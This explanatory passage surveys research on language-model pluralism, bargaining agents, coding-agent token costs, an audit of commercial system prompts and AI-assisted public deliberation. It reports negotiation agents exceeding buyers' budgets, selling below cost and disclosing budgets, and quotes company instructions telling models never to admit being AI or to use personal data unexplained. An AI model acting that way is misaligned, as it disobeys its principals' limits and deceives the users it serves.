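Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. The comparison included only seven models, so a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. Even so, a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views.

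Because large surveys are expensive, the researchers also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict a participant's ratings. They gave it just the person's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question, with no demographic profile. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings, so the language model added little.

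The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated scores and the human ones, but this overstates the agreement. The researchers replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven models in each ranking kept their human scores. The rank correlation between all eight predicted scores in the paper and the human scores is only 0.26. The automated scores for newer models, such as 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro on the political questions, therefore deserve little weight.

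A higher score would not always mean a better answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that nobody supports. The Overton benchmark gives no credit for such views, because real participants have to feel represented, but it does not penalise a model for listing them.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with claims from real online discussions. It found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief.

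## Studies of AI agents and public deliberation since the doctorate

In August 2026 the UT Austin School of Information said that part of Pei's research examines whom an AI agent serves when a company deploys it to deal with users. An agent can fail a user by doing its job badly, or by following instructions from a company whose interests may differ from the user's. Pei and his co-authors have looked for poor performance in simulated sales and in records of coding work, and for conflicts of interest in the instructions that companies write for their products.

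### Agents that bargain over prices

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including vehicles, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew the budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could within the budget, and the seller's agent had to get the highest it could without selling below cost. A negotiation ended when the buyer's agent accepted or walked away, or after 30 rounds.

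Nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pair bargained over each product five times, with the buyer's budget ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the right response was to walk away.

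Every pair had the same products and budgets, so differences in price came from the models. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A merchant would therefore gain more than a shopper from upgrading to a better agent.

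To estimate the cost of a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as a fair match, then replaced one side.

| Weaker model | Price paid when it bought | Price received when it sold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

A price 14% lower would cut the seller's profit by more than 14%. If an item costs the seller $75 and normally sells for $94, the profit would fall from $19 to about $6. The percentages come from only 39 cases in which all the pairs reached a deal, and the average price was about $1.4 million. They mostly reflect property sales and are a poor guide to what a weak agent would cost someone buying a phone.

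Some agents broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and o3, the strongest negotiator overall, in 2.7%. All these breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on the buyers with the least to spend. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices below cost in 7.9% of cases.

Some buyer agents with generous budgets also revealed the budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above the listed one. Discounts shrank by nearly nine percentage points from the smallest budget to the largest. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents that stop bargaining once an offer is affordable. But part of the gap arises because a buyer who can spend only the wholesale cost cannot buy anything without a discount.

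A simulation cannot show how often such losses would occur in real shops. Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept the agents' instructions basic, but a company selling a shopping agent could add a program that blocks any payment over budget. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, so a sale "below cost" might not lose a real merchant money, although the agent still disobeyed its limit. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may break fewer limits, but the side with the better agent would still have an advantage.

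### What coding agents cost

People who use AI agents often pay for each token, usually a word or part of a word, that the model reads or writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of eight models on 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a repair works. Each model attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 attempts.

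The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most were input tokens, because an agent works in rounds and sends the model the whole history again each time. If every round adds *c* tokens, the total input after *n* rounds is

*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *cn*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each round adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes all the earlier text again, 40 rounds take 820,000 input tokens and 80 rounds take 3.24 million, so doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the input. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, but in a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this repeated text was still the largest cost in every phase of the work.

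Token use varied widely even when the same model worked on the same problem. Across the four attempts, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Using more tokens did not reliably improve the result. The success rate rose modestly from a model's lowest-token attempt to its second lowest, then levelled off. In the high-token attempts, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

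These figures come from agents working without a spending limit. An agent that gets stuck may use more tokens because it is failing, so the study does not show that a limit would leave success rates unchanged. The differences between models are firmer evidence, and they show that a user can pay far more for the same successful repair. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on average, and the models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved.

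Bai and colleagues also had each agent inspect the code and estimate its token use before starting. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation, and every model tended to underestimate. "The prediction performance is just really bad," Pei told the UT Austin School of Information. Human experts' estimates of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly. About 11% of the problems they expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem they expected to take under 15 minutes.

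*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap preliminary test can predict the cost of a new task, and that describing the task more carefully can sometimes cut spending substantially. In a follow-on project, Pei aims to train models to work within a budget.

A company that charges by the token earns more when its agent wastes tokens, but token counts cannot show whether this affects how companies design agents. Companies' written instructions are more direct evidence of what the companies want.

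### Instructions in commercial products

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before a user's conversation begins, and users rarely see it. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study on which Pei was a corresponding author, audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products. The study labelled instructions as protective or problematic under eight headings, including honesty, privacy and freedom from manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three agreed.

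The results section reports 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, although the abstract gives a larger total of 3,249 instructions. Only 3% of the labels were problematic, but they affected 34 of the 88 products (39%). One prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI. Another told it to work users' personal information into answers without explanation. Pei said in the August interview that "a lot of" commercial system prompts contain instructions against users' interests, which fairly describes the share of products affected.

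The most common problem, found in 18% of products, was interference with users' control. Many of these instructions told coding assistants and other agents to carry out planned steps without asking for confirmation. Some people choose an agent because it does not keep stopping to ask, so an instruction labeled problematic does not always mean that the company's interests conflict with the user's.

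The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in late 2025. Prompts grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth.

Anthropic's products scored best, averaging 62 protective instructions and 0.1 problematic ones. Anthropic also makes Claude, which generated the first list of labels and was given the company's name with each prompt. Human reviewers checked that list and could add to it, but hiding the names would have been a simple safeguard against favouritism.

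The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed material. Lin and colleagues found a second copy for 50 products, but only 22 of those copies overlapped with the first by more than 70%. Some of the mismatches could be different versions of the same prompt. The collections may also over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract, so the 39% is not an estimate for the whole market. The audit covered only the prompts' text, so it cannot show how often a model followed a bad instruction or how many users this harmed.

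Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before release, with public certificates for those that pass.

### Proposals for loyal agents

Pei also co-wrote *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a working paper with Cheong, Hua and colleagues that compares AI agents with lawyers and estate agents. These professionals have a duty of loyalty and answer for their conduct, so people can trust them without watching everything they do. The paper argues that AI agents are not ready to be trusted in the same way. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission on the same subject, points out that developers, hosts and providers each control part of an agent, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

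Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for companies whose agents serve consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. Such a duty would apply to a company that told its agent to deceive users, but it would do less to help a buyer whose loyal agent bargains badly.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which Pei also co-wrote, proposes that websites publish a small file stating what visiting agents may do. Pei lists two further position papers from 2026, one on a shared protocol for personalising AI and the other against automating peer review without rigorous evaluation. He makes no statement on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation in his interview with the UT Austin School of Information or on his home page.

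### How Deliberation.io works

In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) describe a free, open-source platform on which organisers can build online public deliberations from ready-made parts. A participant might first rate a policy from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The next page could show how everyone else answered (a feature called Face of the Crowd) and ask for a written explanation. Participants can also vote on one another's comments. In another part, Socratic dialogue, a language model asks participants questions about their opinions.

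The team has run its own experiments on these features. In one, people who saw the Face of the Crowd agreed more across party lines on protecting peaceful protest from military force. They were also more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives. In a pilot study, people who saw comments close to their own views before opposing ones felt better represented than people who saw comments in random order. The paper describes these experiments without giving participant numbers.

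An organiser could also use the result on comment order to make people feel better represented without giving them any more influence over the decision.

Washington, D.C. was the first US city to use the platform, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The team began holding discussions there on AI in education in March 2025, as The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports. In July the city used the platform at a public meeting on AI in government. It also opened an online discussion of how much the city government should support AI innovation. The lab has also worked with partners in Ghana.

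Four months later, the city's chief technology officer, Stephen Miller, praised the platform for improving civic engagement. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, which quotes him, does not name a policy that changed because of the platform. Participants were anonymous, and the site did not check where they lived. Miller said this suited the city, which also wanted to hear from commuters. But people chose whether to take part, so their answers cannot be treated as a poll of residents.

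### AI summaries and minority opinions

Officials cannot read thousands of comments closely, so they need summaries. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Pei, Shenzhe Zhu and three others tested how well language models write them. They collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models produce 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how well it represented that opinion.

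Hiring people to rate every new summary would cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. Overall scores ran from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as models received more opinions, but the improvement stopped at about 100. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

To test how well the summaries represented minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses each on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who answered yes as a minority. Every model's summaries represented this group less well than they represented the other participants. On the scoring model's scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. That scale covers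 eight rating points, so these gaps equal about 0.64 and 0.16 points on the original five-point rating.

People can misjudge whether their opinion is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find the responses that differed most in content from others with the same stance or topic. Most models represented these responses less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods identified largely different people, which makes the pattern more convincing. When the researchers selected people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

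The main weakness is the scoring model, whose scores correlated at only about 0.48 with human ratings. That was much better than the 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, but the scoring model could still be biased. If it is poor at detecting unusual opinions in a summary, its scores will show a gap even when the summary is fair. Asking people with minority opinions to rate the summaries would settle this.

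The researchers compared the scoring model's ranking of five summarisers with the human ranking. The rank correlation for representativeness was 0.60, but with only five summarisers, a random order would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

A short summary also has to leave something out. If 2% of participants hold a view, giving it one sentence in fifty may be proportionate, but those participants could still feel poorly represented. How much space a rare opinion deserves is a political question that can't be answered with these scores.

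### The case for deliberation at scale

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that democracies must choose between serious discussion for a few people and superficial participation for many. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, because they need facilitators, venues and payments to participants. Online comment systems can include far more people, but most post an opinion without engaging with anyone else's.

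In the paper, Enríquez and colleagues support using AI mainly because language models can ask people to reflect on their views, summarise contributions and moderate discussions with only a little extra computing for each added participant. They want people to keep control of the conclusions, so they favour AI that finds agreement among statements people have written. They warn that AI that writes the consensus itself may replace deliberation.

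They cite experiments in which AI helped people discuss politics more respectfully without changing their policy views, but acknowledge that such results show only that parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings. Their claim is about what developers should build.

The most serious objection is that whoever designs the software has power over which opinions reach officials who rely on its summaries, even if participants write every comment. The evidence on minority opinions, despite its weaknesses, suggests that this influence may not be neutral. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that critics see a risk of technocratic control, but reply that AI should help citizens express themselves rather than speak for them, and that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention.

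That reply leaves out an option they discuss elsewhere in the paper: online forums with human moderators and little or no AI, which can support productive discussion at a modest scale. A city that values a traceable process might reasonably accept fewer participants. Open-source code, another of the paper's safeguards, lets experts inspect the software. But a participant would still need to compare the summary with the original comments to find out what it omitted.

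In practice, it is also hard to ensure that AI helps people without replacing them. In September 2025, Pei told The Stanford Daily about tests with an AI moderator that "generates the consensus statement" and the questions for the next round. He saw the results as a sign that AI could improve discussions in large groups. The position paper later warned that this use of AI could replace deliberation. Letting participants amend or reject the statement would reduce the risk, but they would still be starting from a statement the AI wrote.

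Public bodies would have to manage these choices. Weinberg (2026) agrees in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI makes structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people, but argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.
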